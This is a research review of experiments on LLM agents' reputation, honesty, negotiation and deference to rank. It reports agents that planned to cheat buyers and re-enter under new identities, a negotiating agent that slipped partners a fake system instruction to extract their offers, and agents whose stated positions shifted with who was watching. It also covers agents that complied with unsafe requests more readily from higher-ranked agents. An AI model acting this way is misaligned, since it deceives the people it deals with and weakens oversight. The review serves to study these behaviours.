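The researchers asked sellers about their intentions before the sellers acted. Every seller planned to cheat near the end of the game, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it. In 63% of cases, sellers also planned to return under a new identity, and in 43% they planned to exploit the early rounds, before any ratings were visible. The plans to cheat at the end and to return under a new identity exploit the same weaknesses that reputation has in the donation game.

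The sellers cheated less than their plans suggested. On average, about 46 of the 357 sales in each run (13%) were counterfeit. When an agent states a plan in answer to a question, the question may also influence the plan. The amount of cheating depended heavily on the set-up. When sellers could exchange messages, counterfeit sales fell to between 7 and 10 per run, even though the researchers had planted messages about rising fees, price wars and debts to tempt them to cheat.

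Lei and colleagues also tested a "warrant", a deposit that a seller could stake on its claim about an item. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and would receive the deposit if it was false. The deposit on an item sold as high-quality was $8, so a seller caught cheating lost $2 instead of making $6. With warrants, counterfeit sales fell from about 46 to 14 per run, while total sales rose to 462. A warrant works even in the last round or against a seller with a new name, since the penalty doesn't depend on future customers. The results come from only five runs of each market.

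### A penalty based on noisy complaints

The buyers in Lei and colleagues' study could see exactly what they had bought. The operator of a real platform often has only complaints as evidence, and some of them are mistaken. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a reputation penalty for this situation.

Their sellers write product listings and may add attributes that the product doesn't have, such as "organic" or "fully waterproof". If H is the harm done by false claims, on a scale from 0 to 1, the complaint rate is roughly

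D = p × H + e × (1 − H),

where p is the chance that a misled buyer complains and e is the chance that a satisfied buyer complains by mistake. The platform sees D but not H. Lowering a seller's rating in proportion to D would therefore also punish honest sellers, whose complaint rate is e rather than zero. The rating recovers a little each round, so an honest seller's rating would settle below the maximum and stay there.

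The researchers solve this by having the platform ignore complaints up to a threshold τ, slightly above e. In their base case, e is 5% and τ is 7.5%. An honest seller has a complaint rate of 5% and loses nothing. If p is 60%, a seller with H = 0.2 has a complaint rate of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 16%, and the platform penalises the 8.5 percentage points above the threshold.

A second adjustment deals with trust. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers examine the claims of well-rated sellers less closely, so p falls as the rating r rises from 0 to 1. To compensate, their full penalty is

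c × (1 + λr) × (D − τ), whenever D is above τ,

where c sets the overall severity. With their value of λ, 3.6, the same excess of complaints costs a top-rated seller 4.6 times as much as a seller with a rating of zero. The platform cannot work out λ from complaints alone, because it never learns which buyers were misled, so this part depends on an assumption about how buyers behave.

In simulated markets with 30 sellers, honest sellers kept all their sales under this penalty, compared with 91% under a strong penalty proportional to complaints and 96% under each of three established reputation rules. The penalty also protected buyers directly, because badly rated sellers reached fewer of them. This protection works even if a seller doesn't understand or care about its rating.

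It is less clear whether sellers did care. Yang and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They told sellers to maximise their own long-run sales, showed them their star ratings every round and explained that sales depended on those ratings. They did not mention that false claims would lower the ratings. They compared four conditions.

| Condition | Penalty for complaints | Note added to the prompt |
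|---|---|---|
| A | No | None |
| B | No | Neutral advice to review the listing's wording and layout |
| C | Yes | The same neutral advice |
| D | Yes | After a fall in rating, advice to reverse the last change |

Fabrication, measured as the share of added attributes that were false, was about the same in A, B and C. So the penalty alone did almost nothing to make sellers more honest, even though it reduced their sales. In D, when the note stayed in the prompt after the first fall in rating, fabrication was about 60 percentage points lower than in B for Gemma and Llama, and 17 and 34 points lower for the other two models. When the note appeared only in the round after a fall, sellers started fabricating again as soon as their rating recovered.

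Yang and colleagues conclude that sellers became honest out of self-interest, since they lied when lying carried no penalty and stopped when it reduced their sales. But the note in D told sellers that their last change was hurting them and that they should reverse it, so a seller that was only obeying the note would behave the same way. The researchers also report that when a version of the note appeared every round, sellers became honest even where lying carried no penalty, which looks more like obedience than concern for a rating.

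Perhaps the sellers wanted a better rating but couldn't tell which of their claims had damaged it. Yang and colleagues tested something close to this by explaining in every prompt that false claims lead to complaints, a lower rating and fewer buyers. The sellers then often wrote that they would withdraw a claim to win back sales, yet about half of the attributes they added were still false. The sellers were also bad at gaming the system. When the researchers explained that the platform forgave a few complaints and told a seller to stay just below the limit, it exceeded the limit and its rating collapsed. None of the four models was close to the best available in 2026, so newer ones may handle ratings more skilfully, whether honestly or dishonestly.

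### Customers who keep coming back

A more capable model, GPT-5.1, did not behave very differently in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026). It played both sides of a market for expert services, such as medical treatment, in which customers have to rely on the expert's diagnosis. Four experts set prices, and each of four customers chose an expert or stayed out of the market. An expert could give a cheap treatment that failed to solve a serious problem, or provide the cheap treatment and charge for an expensive one.

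The same agents met for 16 rounds. In half the markets, customers could recognise each expert from one round to the next, and in the other half the researchers shuffled the experts' labels. Each customer saw only their own history, so an expert could build a separate reputation with each customer but not a public one.

Being recognisable had little effect on experts' honesty. Experts with no stated objective were about 6 percentage points less likely to under-treat a serious problem when customers could recognise them, and about 2 points less likely to overcharge, but both kinds of cheating remained very common. Experts told to maximise their own payoff almost always under-treated, whether or not customers could recognise them. Telling experts to care about fairness or the total payoff reduced both kinds of cheating far more than letting customers recognise them.

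One reason is that customers chose mainly by price and kept returning to experts who had cheated them. In markets with self-interested experts, customers together earned $55 over the 16 rounds when they could tell the experts apart, compared with $160 when they couldn't. They would have earned $102 by staying out of the market. When the experts had no stated objective, customers earned more with recognition ($184) than without it ($103).

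An expert whose customers return anyway has no reason to build a good reputation, so these results don't show that GPT-5.1 would neglect its reputation if it affected whether customers returned. The agents also knew the game would end after 16 rounds, and standard theory predicts no benefit from reputation in that case. But reputation had more consistently positive effects in the human experiments that Erlei and Meub use for comparison, although people faced the same rules. The agents' results fit the weak effects of public records in some of the social dilemmas, where agents also gave their partners little reward for good conduct.

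### Warmth and dominance in one-off negotiations

Negotiators may want a reputation for being fair or tough. The largest experiment on negotiating agents can't show whether the agents want either. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for agents, which held 180,098 negotiations with one another. In the final round, the agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer.

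The researchers used GPT-4.5 to score each agent's instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and understanding of the other side) and for dominance (firmness and pressing one's own interests). An agent could score high on both. Warm agents reached agreement more often and earned more points overall. In negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned fewer points and dominant agents earned more. Warmth seems to have helped by keeping the other side negotiating, while the deals that dominant agents lost partly offset the better terms they won.

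MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two negotiating agents. "The Art of the Deal", which had instructions to use ruthless tactics, did badly because others often walked away. "Therapist 2.0", which had instructions to build rapport above all else and then use what it learned to get as much as it could from the deal, did well. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautions in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it can't realistically leave.

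None of this is reputation-building. Vaccaro and colleagues studied only one-shot negotiations, so a satisfied partner could not return the favour later or recommend the agent to others. The agents were also warm because their designers had instructed them to be. The competition gave the designers a reason to do this by including the other side's satisfaction in the scoring.

An agent called "Inject+Voss" sent its partners a fake system instruction to list their planned offers, including their final one, with an assurance that the agent wouldn't see the answers. It was among the best at claiming value for itself but ranked in the bottom 12% for its partners' satisfaction. Its only penalty in the competition was lost points in the ranking, but if partners had remembered the trick or warned others about it, the agent would presumably have found fewer victims.

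### Bargaining with the same partners again

Some recent studies let agents bargain repeatedly, but the agents often carry over information about prices rather than opinions of each other. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), for example, an agent runs a business for a simulated year and buys repeatedly from suppliers whose prompts contain their past deals with it. The lowest price a supplier has accepted shows what it is willing to take, so the agent should open the next negotiation at or below that price. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), agents receive a list of earlier prices and their own rewards, and the researchers ask them to reflect on it and improve. An agent can learn to bargain better this way without its reputation changing.

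Researchers sometimes see an advantage in agents carrying nothing over from one negotiation to the next. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) notes that an agent that has just faced a hostile partner can start its next negotiation with its assigned personality intact. This makes experiments on warmth and dominance cleaner, but it removes the memory that reputation depends on.

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing reputation in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*. Five parties, including a company called SkyDrop and a couriers' guild, negotiated 20 different projects in a row. Each project had five issues with four options each, and a deal needed four of the five votes within 15 rounds. One party secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. The other four could outvote it, and every project had at least seven possible deals that all four should have accepted.

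After each game, every agent gave each of the others a trust score between 0 and 1, based on the public record of proposals, votes and stated reasons. These private scores were all that agents carried into the next game. The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. In the version with two tough but honest bargainers, agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of cases by the fifth game. When agents could choose their own criteria, they put about three quarters of the weight on whether a party had been consistent and willing to compromise.

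The agents also acted on these scores. When an offer was good enough for them, they accepted it 46–58% of the time from a party they trusted and 19–42% of the time from one they distrusted. Yet having the scores did not significantly increase the number of deals. In many failed games, one honest party held out for better terms and voted against an acceptable offer, as did the saboteur, and their two votes were enough to block it. The honest party usually knew who the saboteur was, but it recognised in only 0.8% of these cases that its vote was decisive.

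The researchers then added guidance on how to use trust when proposing and voting. Grok's agreement rate was up to 23 percentage points higher than without any scores, and Gemini's was up to 16 points higher. Guidance brought no such gains when everyone had the same neutral score, so the agents also needed accurate scores. But the guidance itself mattered, because Grok improved with it when given the same scores that had made little difference before. The sellers' star ratings likewise had little effect on results until the researchers explained how to use them.

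Sarker and colleagues studied how agents judge others, but did not test whether an agent would compromise to be judged well. Agents could not see what the others thought of them, and the researchers did not compare how much agents conceded with and without a later game. They could test this by running the same negotiations with public scores and checking whether agents concede more in early games than in one they know is the last.

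## Whether agents act differently when others can see them

The most direct test of whether agents invest in their own reputations is to keep the partner the same and change who can see the agent's choice. Being seen gives the agent no new information about its partner, so an agent that only judges others should act the same in public and in private. For cooperation, the measure is:

image concern = cooperation rate in public − cooperation rate in private.

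*SODE* (Social Dynamics Evaluation; Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) measured image concern in five small open models, using 1,000 one-round prisoner's dilemmas against strangers. The agent saw its opponent's recent choices and a public score from −5 to 5. In half the games, the researchers told the agent that future opponents would see its choice, and that its own score would rise by 1 if it cooperated and fall by 1 if it defected. In the other half, they told it that its choice was anonymous and would leave no record.

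They also measured how agents responded to the opponent's score by subtracting the cooperation rate with low-scoring opponents (−5 to −3) from the rate with high-scoring opponents (3 to 5).

| Models | Response to partner's score | Image concern |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Olmo-3-7B-Think) | 0.532 | 0.116 |
| Instruction-tuned (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B) | 0.372 | 0.039 |

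Reasoning models cooperated about 12 percentage points more often in public than in private, and the other models about 4 points more often. Both groups reacted far more to their partner's reputation than to the chance of improving their own. The two measures aren't quite comparable, though, because partners' reputation scores varied by up to 10 points, while one choice could change an agent's own score by only 1.

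Jung and colleagues report image concern only as an average for each group, which may hide large differences between models. In their separate test with repeated games, for example, Qwen3-8B cooperated 53 points more with generous partners than with exploitative ones, while Olmo cooperated only 2 points more. The instruction-tuned models' image concern may be little more than noise, since they cooperated more in private than in public at some partner scores.

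### An audience and a payoff at the same time

The notice in SODE changed more than who could see an agent's choice. An agent that expects future opponents to see its choice can also expect them to treat it better if it cooperates, so even if it cares only about points, it has a reason to cooperate that it doesn't have in private. No future opponents appeared, but the agent could reasonably have expected them. The notice also marked cooperation with a plus and defection with a minus, so an obedient model may have taken it as a hint about what the researchers wanted.

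Repeated games often make it hard to separate the effect of being seen from the effect of possible rewards and punishments. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) compared groups in which agents saw every member's contribution to a common pot with groups in which they saw only the average. The game lasted ten rounds, so agents that saw individual contributions could reward or punish them in later rounds.

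Researchers could separate the audience from the payoff by varying each one independently. In a donation game, this would require four conditions:

- **Private, no consequences:** nobody learns whether the agent gave, and its choice has no effect on later rewards.
- **Private, consequences:** nobody learns whether it gave, but the software later pays it for giving, by as much as a good reputation would have earned.
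- **Visible, no consequences:** others see the choice, but the session then ends and they cannot reward or punish the agent.
- **Visible, consequences:** others see the choice and can decide whether to help the agent later.

The invented numbers below show how often three hypothetical agents might give in each condition.

| Hypothetical agent | Private, no consequences | Private, consequences | Visible, no consequences | Visible, consequences |
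|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks standing instrumentally | 20% | 70% | 20% | 70% |
| Seeks standing terminally | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Does neither | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

SODE compares only the first and last conditions. On that comparison, both agents that seek standing would have an image concern of 50 points, even though one wants the later reward and the other, the terminal seeker, wants the standing itself. The third condition distinguishes them because only the terminal seeker still gives more when others can see it but cannot reward it. The last agent is generous for reasons unrelated to standing.

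A real agent could combine these motives. It might also give when the software pays it directly but fail to work out that a good reputation also leads to payment. It would then give 70% of the time in the second condition and 20% in the other three.

A test of whether agents seek reputation also has to make them give up something of their own. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, assigned agents to groups with arbitrary names and asked them to divide ten points between a member of their own group and a member of another. When the agents couldn't keep any points, twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models clearly favoured their own group, by a median of about 6 points. When they could keep points, the gap fell to about 2. Loyalty or generosity that takes nothing from an agent is therefore weak evidence of what it would give up for its reputation.

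### Visible choices without later rewards

A few experiments include an audience but offer no later reward. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues, 2025), four GPT-4o mini agents played a single round of a public goods game. Each agent started with $20 and got back only 40 cents for each dollar it contributed. Agents contributed about 60% of their money when the others could overhear the amount and about 35% when they told it only to a moderator in a separate room.

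This looks like a concern for appearances, since the game had no later rounds. But the players announced their contributions one after another, so in the open version later players also heard what earlier ones had given. They may have been matching those contributions rather than trying to look generous. The first player's choice would be a better test. The result also comes from only five games in each condition. The researchers chose the experiment to see whether agents would reproduce a known human result, in which people gave about 6 percentage points more when contributions were visible. The agents also gave more, but their increase was much larger.

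In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) tested three of the four conditions with a vote instead of a donation. They told an agent that it was in a meeting of 20 participants choosing whether to display an apple or a banana. The agent privately preferred one fruit, but the peers it had asked informally all preferred the other. The researchers measured how often the agent voted with those peers, using 120 votes for each combination of condition and number of peers.

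Four of the six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 70B) conformed more on a named ballot than on an anonymous one. Llama 3.1 8B hardly conformed under any condition. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to the named ballot, but conformed much more when the researchers added that the vote would affect a later evaluation. It also conformed more when it would continue working with the same group.

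GPT-5.1's votes fit the instrumental pattern, because visibility affected them mainly when being seen had consequences. The other four models seem closer to the terminal pattern, but the basic named ballot didn't rule out later consequences. People who vote together often meet again, and the agents may have assumed that they would too. They also gave up almost nothing by voting for a different fruit. Bito and colleagues didn't include an anonymous vote with consequences, such as a hidden bonus for voting with the majority.

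The gossip experiment by Zhu and colleagues gives some evidence in the other direction, since most of their models almost never gave anything in public when the game had a known end. However, those agents were told to care only about their payoffs.

### An audience compared with a monitor

An agent may also respond differently to an audience that reads its words than to a monitor that evaluates them. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) compared the two in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, using 100 debates about whether AI is conscious. Four GPT-5.2 agents debated for ten rounds, with no rewards for their performance.

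The researchers measured vocabulary variety as the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The table shows how much this ratio rose between the first and last rounds, along with the average message length.

| What the agents were told | Rise in vocabulary variety | Characters per message |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring and evaluating them | 24.9% | 1,205 |
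| Unspecified observers are monitoring and evaluating them | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An automated AI system is monitoring and evaluating them | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is monitoring them | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| University researchers are their audience but are not monitoring them | 17.7% | 1,239 |

Agents wrote messages about 3% longer for an audience than in the other conditions, a statistically clear difference. Vocabulary differed significantly only between monitoring by university researchers and an unmonitored audience, not between being monitored and being unobserved. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo suggest that human monitors affect agents more than automated ones do, but the results for the AI monitor didn't differ significantly from any other condition.

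These are changes in style. The agents made similar arguments in every condition, although monitored agents used more numbered lists and headings. They didn't abandon a position, share a resource or give up anything else to make a good impression. The models may simply have learned to write more formally when a prompt mentions researchers and evaluation. The vocabulary results also have no consistent direction, since variety rose less with an audience than with no observer. The study is useful evidence that descriptions of observers can affect an agent's writing, but very little evidence that agents seek reputation.

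### Public and off-the-record positions

In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) studied whether an agent takes a different position when its partner can't see its answer. Two agents running on the same model discussed a decision for five rounds. At each turn, an agent first gave a confidential answer and then made a public statement. Each answer began with one of two positions. Only the public statements became part of the conversation, so later confidential answers couldn't draw on earlier ones.

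In each of the three scenarios, one agent had a reason to care what a more powerful partner thought:

- An early-career researcher and a senior coauthor discussed whether to submit a paper now or finish more experiments first.
- A mid-level manager and a senior leader discussed whether to promote the leader's preferred candidate.
- An environmental group's policy director and the chair of its coalition discussed whether to endorse a climate bill with weak enforcement.

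The experimenters then varied the background. Some versions added nothing to the roles. Others strengthened the less powerful agent's side of the argument, for example by mentioning that a rival had published first when the researcher delayed an earlier paper. The rest gave that agent a reason to side with its partner, either a past favour, such as the senior leader having secured the manager's promotion, or future dependence, such as the senior coauthor leading the researcher's tenure committee. The experimenters never told the agents to agree, persuade each other or maximise a reward.

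Across ten models and 750 debates, the less powerful agent's public position differed from its off-the-record position in 2.8% of turns without added background, and in 0.5% when the background supported its own side. When the agent had a reason to side with its partner, the two positions differed in 39.9% of turns. The table gives the results by model, and almost every figure is based on 75 turns.

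| Model | No added background | Past favour | Future dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 20.0% | 21.3% |
| GLM-5 | 5.4% | 82.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.4% | 13.3% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 12.0% | 30.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| Grok 4 | 0.0% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 5.3% | 25.3% | 9.3% |
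| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0.0% | 37.3% | 8.0% |

An agent whose public and off-the-record answers rarely diverge may still have given way to the pressure in both. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's answers never diverged under future dependence, but it sided with its partner in a third of turns, both publicly and off the record. Under the same pressure, GPT-5.4 sided with its partner publicly in every turn and off the record in a third of them.

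Across the ten models, public agreement with the powerful partner averaged 2% without added background, 44% after a past favour and 53% under future dependence. Off-the-record agreement averaged 3%, 13% and 23%, respectively. Future dependence therefore changed public positions more than a past favour did, but caused less divergence between public and off-the-record positions.

An audience alone made little difference, which counts against agents seeking reputation or status for its own sake in these scenarios. The rise under future dependence looks instrumental. But past favours had almost as much effect, even though they carried no prospect of further reward. Agents may have been acting out gratitude or trying to live up to a good reputation, since the "favour" in the paper scenario was that the senior coauthor had publicly praised the researcher's rigour.

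The study combines public and private answers with high and low stakes, which nearly fills all four cells of the two-by-two design. But a confidential answer couldn't affect the agent's tenure or funding, so the study doesn't test private choices that have consequences for the agent. None of the other studies in this section does either.

Some agents said off the record that they had taken a public position because of the relationship. One running on Qwen 3.5 wrote that it had conceded to protect its chances of tenure, and one running on Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it had backed the chair to keep access to coalition funding. Others cited loyalty to a sponsor. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues found such explanations in "a meaningful subset" of cases but did not publish a count.

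A survey of the agents gives a rough estimate of the effect. When agents had a reason to side with their partner, they put more weight on professional and social pressures in off-the-record answers than in public ones, but only by 3.2% of the scale on average. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the difference was 16.3%.

### Whether off-the-record answers are more sincere

The off-the-record answer was usually closer to the position the agent took when it had no reason to please its partner. It is therefore a better guide to what the agent would recommend without that pressure, though it may not be the agent's real opinion.

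But that position came partly from the prompt. The manager's instructions described it as not fully convinced that the candidate was ready and inclined to delay the promotion, and the policy director's instructions similarly described it as inclined to delay the endorsement. In these scenarios, an agent could appear to give an independent opinion just by repeating its instructions. This can't explain all of the divergence, because the paper scenario produced the most, and the early-career researcher in that scenario was given no such inclination.

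The request for a confidential answer may also invite a confession. If a story mentions a debt to a powerful sponsor and then gives a character a chance to speak privately, readers expect the character to bring up the debt. Agents rarely changed position off the record when the researchers added no background, so confidentiality alone wasn't enough, but agents also had much less to confess in those versions. Even the more powerful agents, which weren't under comparable pressure, sometimes made private admissions. Claude Opus 4.6, playing the coalition chair, conceded off the record that its proposed compromise was weaker than it had claimed.

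Private answers were sometimes less independent than public ones. When DeepSeek V3.2 would later depend on a powerful partner, it sided with that partner in 27% of its off-the-record answers but only 11% of its public ones. In one promotion debate, Grok 4 publicly emphasised formal criteria, then privately supported the candidate out of gratitude to the sponsor.

The agents' explanations may also be unreliable because an agent explaining off the record why it had agreed in an earlier round could read its public statements but not its earlier confidential ones. It may have inferred a plausible motive from the conversation and the background, as an outside reader could. Public positions changed when the researchers added a favour or a future dependence, which is stronger evidence that the relationship mattered.

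Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues treat the off-the-record answers as a second kind of output to compare with the public answers, not as evidence of what the model believes. An agent writing off the record still has an audience, since someone asked for the answer. A secret ballot that decided the promotion would be a better test, because the private answer would then have an effect. If agents that publicly supported the candidate voted against the promotion, their off-the-record answers would at least predict what they do when their partner can't find out. A hidden payment for voting with the sponsor would add the missing condition, a private choice with consequences.

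## Who defers to whom when agents are given ranks

In Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues' debates, seniority had very little effect unless it came with a favour or future dependence. In other experiments, where agents had ranks but no favours to trade, some still deferred to rank. How much they deferred depended on the model, the wording of the prompt and, most of all, how many other agents took the same side.

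### Expectation states theory

The sociologist Joseph Berger and his colleagues developed expectation states theory to explain why, within minutes of meeting, some members of a group of equals talk more than others and get their way more often. According to the theory, people guess how competent each member is from visible traits such as occupation, gender or race, and then defer to the members they expect most from, even when the trait has nothing to do with the task.

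The guesses also tend to be self-fulfilling. Members give more chances to speak to someone they expect to do well, and they judge that person's suggestions more kindly, so that person ends up with more influence even if the first guess was wrong.

Barkett describes the classic experiment, which Berger's group published in 1972. Pairs of enlisted airmen sat apart and judged whether rectangles contained more black or more white. The areas were nearly equal, so neither answer was obvious. The experimenters told the airmen that one of the pair was an officer, although both held the same rank. Each airman chose an answer, saw his partner's choice and then chose again. Those who believed their partner outranked them deferred more often, even though military rank doesn't indicate how well someone judges rectangles.

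### A senior expert and a junior trainee

Barkett's version replaces the airmen with two agents and the rectangles with film reviews. Each trial has four steps:

1. Both agents read the same review and rate it from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive).
2. Each agent, which already has a description of its own position, learns its partner's credentials.
3. Each agent sees both ratings.
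4. Each agent gives a final rating. The prompt tells it that considering its partner's judgement is legitimate and valuable, and that only accuracy matters.

An agent counts as deferring if its final rating moves more than 0.01 towards its partner's first rating. Barkett ran about 500 trials in each condition, with a new pair of agents for each trial. Some pairs were two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. Others combined GPT-4.1 nano with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model.

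| Pair | Ranks | First agent deferred | Second agent deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano | First senior, second junior | 24% | 59% |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano | Equal | 43% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | First senior, second junior | 37% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Equal | 76% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | None mentioned | 76% | 75% |
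| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | First junior, second senior | 77% | 74% |

When two copies of the same model were given different ranks, the junior deferred about 15 percentage points more often than copies of equal rank did, and the senior about 18 points less often. When a stronger model was paired with a weaker one, the weaker model deferred in 74–78% of trials whatever its rank. The stronger model deferred in 37% of trials when it was the senior and about 75% when it was the junior.

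Barkett concludes that differences in ability override rank, perhaps because the models have some implicit sense of which of them is more capable. This is hard to reconcile with the results for equal ranks, where the stronger model deferred about as often as the weaker one, and far more often than it deferred to a copy of itself. The prompts also didn't name the partner's model, so an agent had only one number and a description to judge by.

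The way deference was counted may be enough to explain these results, even if neither model could tell which was the better judge. Barkett counted deference across all trials, whereas Berger's group looked only at trials in which the partners disagreed. Two agents that start from the same rating can't move towards each other, and copies of one model presumably agree more often than two different models do, which would lower the copies' deference rates. If the unequal models disagreed on, say, 80% of the reviews, then agents deferring in 75–78% of trials were already giving way almost every time they could, and a lower rank could hardly raise the rate. On this reading, GPT-3.5 Turbo ignored its rank, while GPT-4.1 nano stuck to its own rating when the prompt called it senior.

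Deference also depended heavily on how the ranks were worded. In a pilot, Barkett gave the agents different credentials and experience, as a human study might, and the gap in deference was only 6 points, which could easily be chance. The 35-point gap appeared after Barkett rewrote the descriptions to name a "senior expert and team leader" and a "junior trainee" and to specify whose judgement should carry more weight. Barkett takes this to mean that the models respond more to instructions about authority than to social cues.

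That makes the experiment a weak test of expectation states theory, which is about what people infer when nobody tells them whom to follow. The credentials were also relevant to the task, unlike the airmen's ranks, so deferring because of them could have been sensible. Because each pair met only once, the experiment can't show whether a first impression would develop into a stable hierarchy, as it does in human groups. Both models are much less capable than those available in 2026.

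### How a title affects the agent that holds it

In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied longer conversations, using GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. Two agents took turns writing a total of 12 messages about which of two texts was better. One had the role of "General Public" and always spoke first. The other had one of nine titles, such as judge, mentor or expert. The prompts were otherwise the same, and neither text was clearly better.

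The ordinary agent usually moved towards its titled partner. When DeepSeek R1 played both parts on one set of texts, for example, the ordinary agent's choice matched the expert's in 83% of cases before the expert had spoken and in 95% by the end. With GPT-4o, agreement rose from 70% to 76%. Titles based on formal position had less effect than the others. On the same texts, GPT-4o's ordinary agents moved towards judges, foremen and managers by less than 2 points on average after four messages, and towards partners with other titles by about 8.

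But people also converge when they talk to equals, so Choi and colleagues ran a second experiment. They took conversations between two ordinary agents and changed only the second agent's title. They then tracked the first agent's choice through the conversation and compared it with the second agent's initial choice.

With DeepSeek R1, the first agent eventually agreed with the second about 99% of the time when neither had a title, so a title could hardly have increased its deference. The second agent's initial choice did change. It matched the first agent's opening choice 94% of the time when both were members of the public, but only 80–88% of the time when the second agent had a title. GPT-4o showed a larger drop, from 91% to between 54% and 74%, but this is harder to interpret because GPT-4o often avoided choosing by giving both texts the same score.

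Choi and colleagues conclude that authority works mainly because the titled agent sticks to its position while the ordinary agent is flexible with everyone. This fits Barkett's finding that being called senior made GPT-4.1 nano less willing to revise its rating. However, Choi and colleagues recorded the titled agent's choice only once, after its first message, so they have evidence that a title makes an agent more independent at the start, but not that it holds out for the rest of the conversation.

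A group's decision can tilt towards the titled agent even if nobody gives that agent's opinion extra weight, because only one side bargains. This complicates the usual idea of authority bias, which *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as an authority swaying a decision more than its evidence justifies.

### Principals and teachers, chefs and sous-chefs

*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) tested whether agents in unequal jobs talk as people do. The study used 14 pairs of roles, including principal and teacher, bishop and priest, and head chef and sous-chef, and gave each agent a short personal description. The conversations ran for up to 15 turns. Human judges saw a difference in standing in 96.5% of the pairs they checked.

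Two of the tests were about pronouns. In human groups, leaders tend to say "we" more and "I" less than the people they lead. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 clearly showed the same pattern. With GPT-4.1, the higher-ranking agent used fewer words such as "I" and "me" than the lower-ranking agent (1.7% of its words, compared with 2.3%) and more words such as "we" and "our" (3.7%, compared with 2.9%). The two Llama models had much smaller differences in the same direction, and Qwen 2.5 7B and Microsoft's Phi had practically none.

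People also adapt their style to the person they are talking to, and those of lower rank do so more. Vijjini and colleagues measured this in agents by comparing how often the agents used eight kinds of small words, such as articles, conjunctions and prepositions. Suppose that pronouns make up 1% of the words principals use with each other and 4% of the words teachers use with each other. A teacher who drops below 2.5% when talking to a principal is closer to the principals' rate than to the teachers', and counts as coordinating on pronouns.

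Agents running on the open models coordinated on six or seven of the eight word types, whether they were the boss or the subordinate. Lower-ranking agents scored slightly higher, by at most 0.7 of a word type, but the differences were not statistically significant. The GPT models had the most human-like pronoun use but coordinated the least, on only about four of the eight types, which may be no more than chance. No model clearly showed the deferential pattern, in which subordinates coordinate more than bosses.

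The other two tests come closer to measuring deference. In one, an agent tried to change its partner's mind, starting from an argument taken from a collection of persuasive dialogues. In the other, an agent made a request that a model ought to refuse, though some requests were as mild as asking for a dirty joke. GPT-5 judged whether the partner had at least partly changed its mind or complied, and human checkers agreed with its judgments about four times in five.

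| Model | Persuaded by lower rank | Persuaded by higher rank | Complied with lower rank | Complied with higher rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

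With every model, higher-ranking agents were more successful at persuading others, by 2 to 6 points, and at getting them to comply with unsafe requests, by 2 to 4 points. Compliance rates were low, so the compliance gaps are larger in relative terms. GPT-4.1, for example, was about 60% more likely to comply with a superior than with a subordinate. In a further test of model sizes, Mistral 24B was an exception and complied slightly less often with superiors (2.2%) than with subordinates (2.4%).

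Vijjini and colleagues suggest that larger models are less susceptible to rank, but the evidence is shaky for Llama 3.1 70B. In their separate turn-by-turn results, a superior persuades it 21–23% of the time rather than 18.5%, which would make its gap nearly as large as the small Llama model's.

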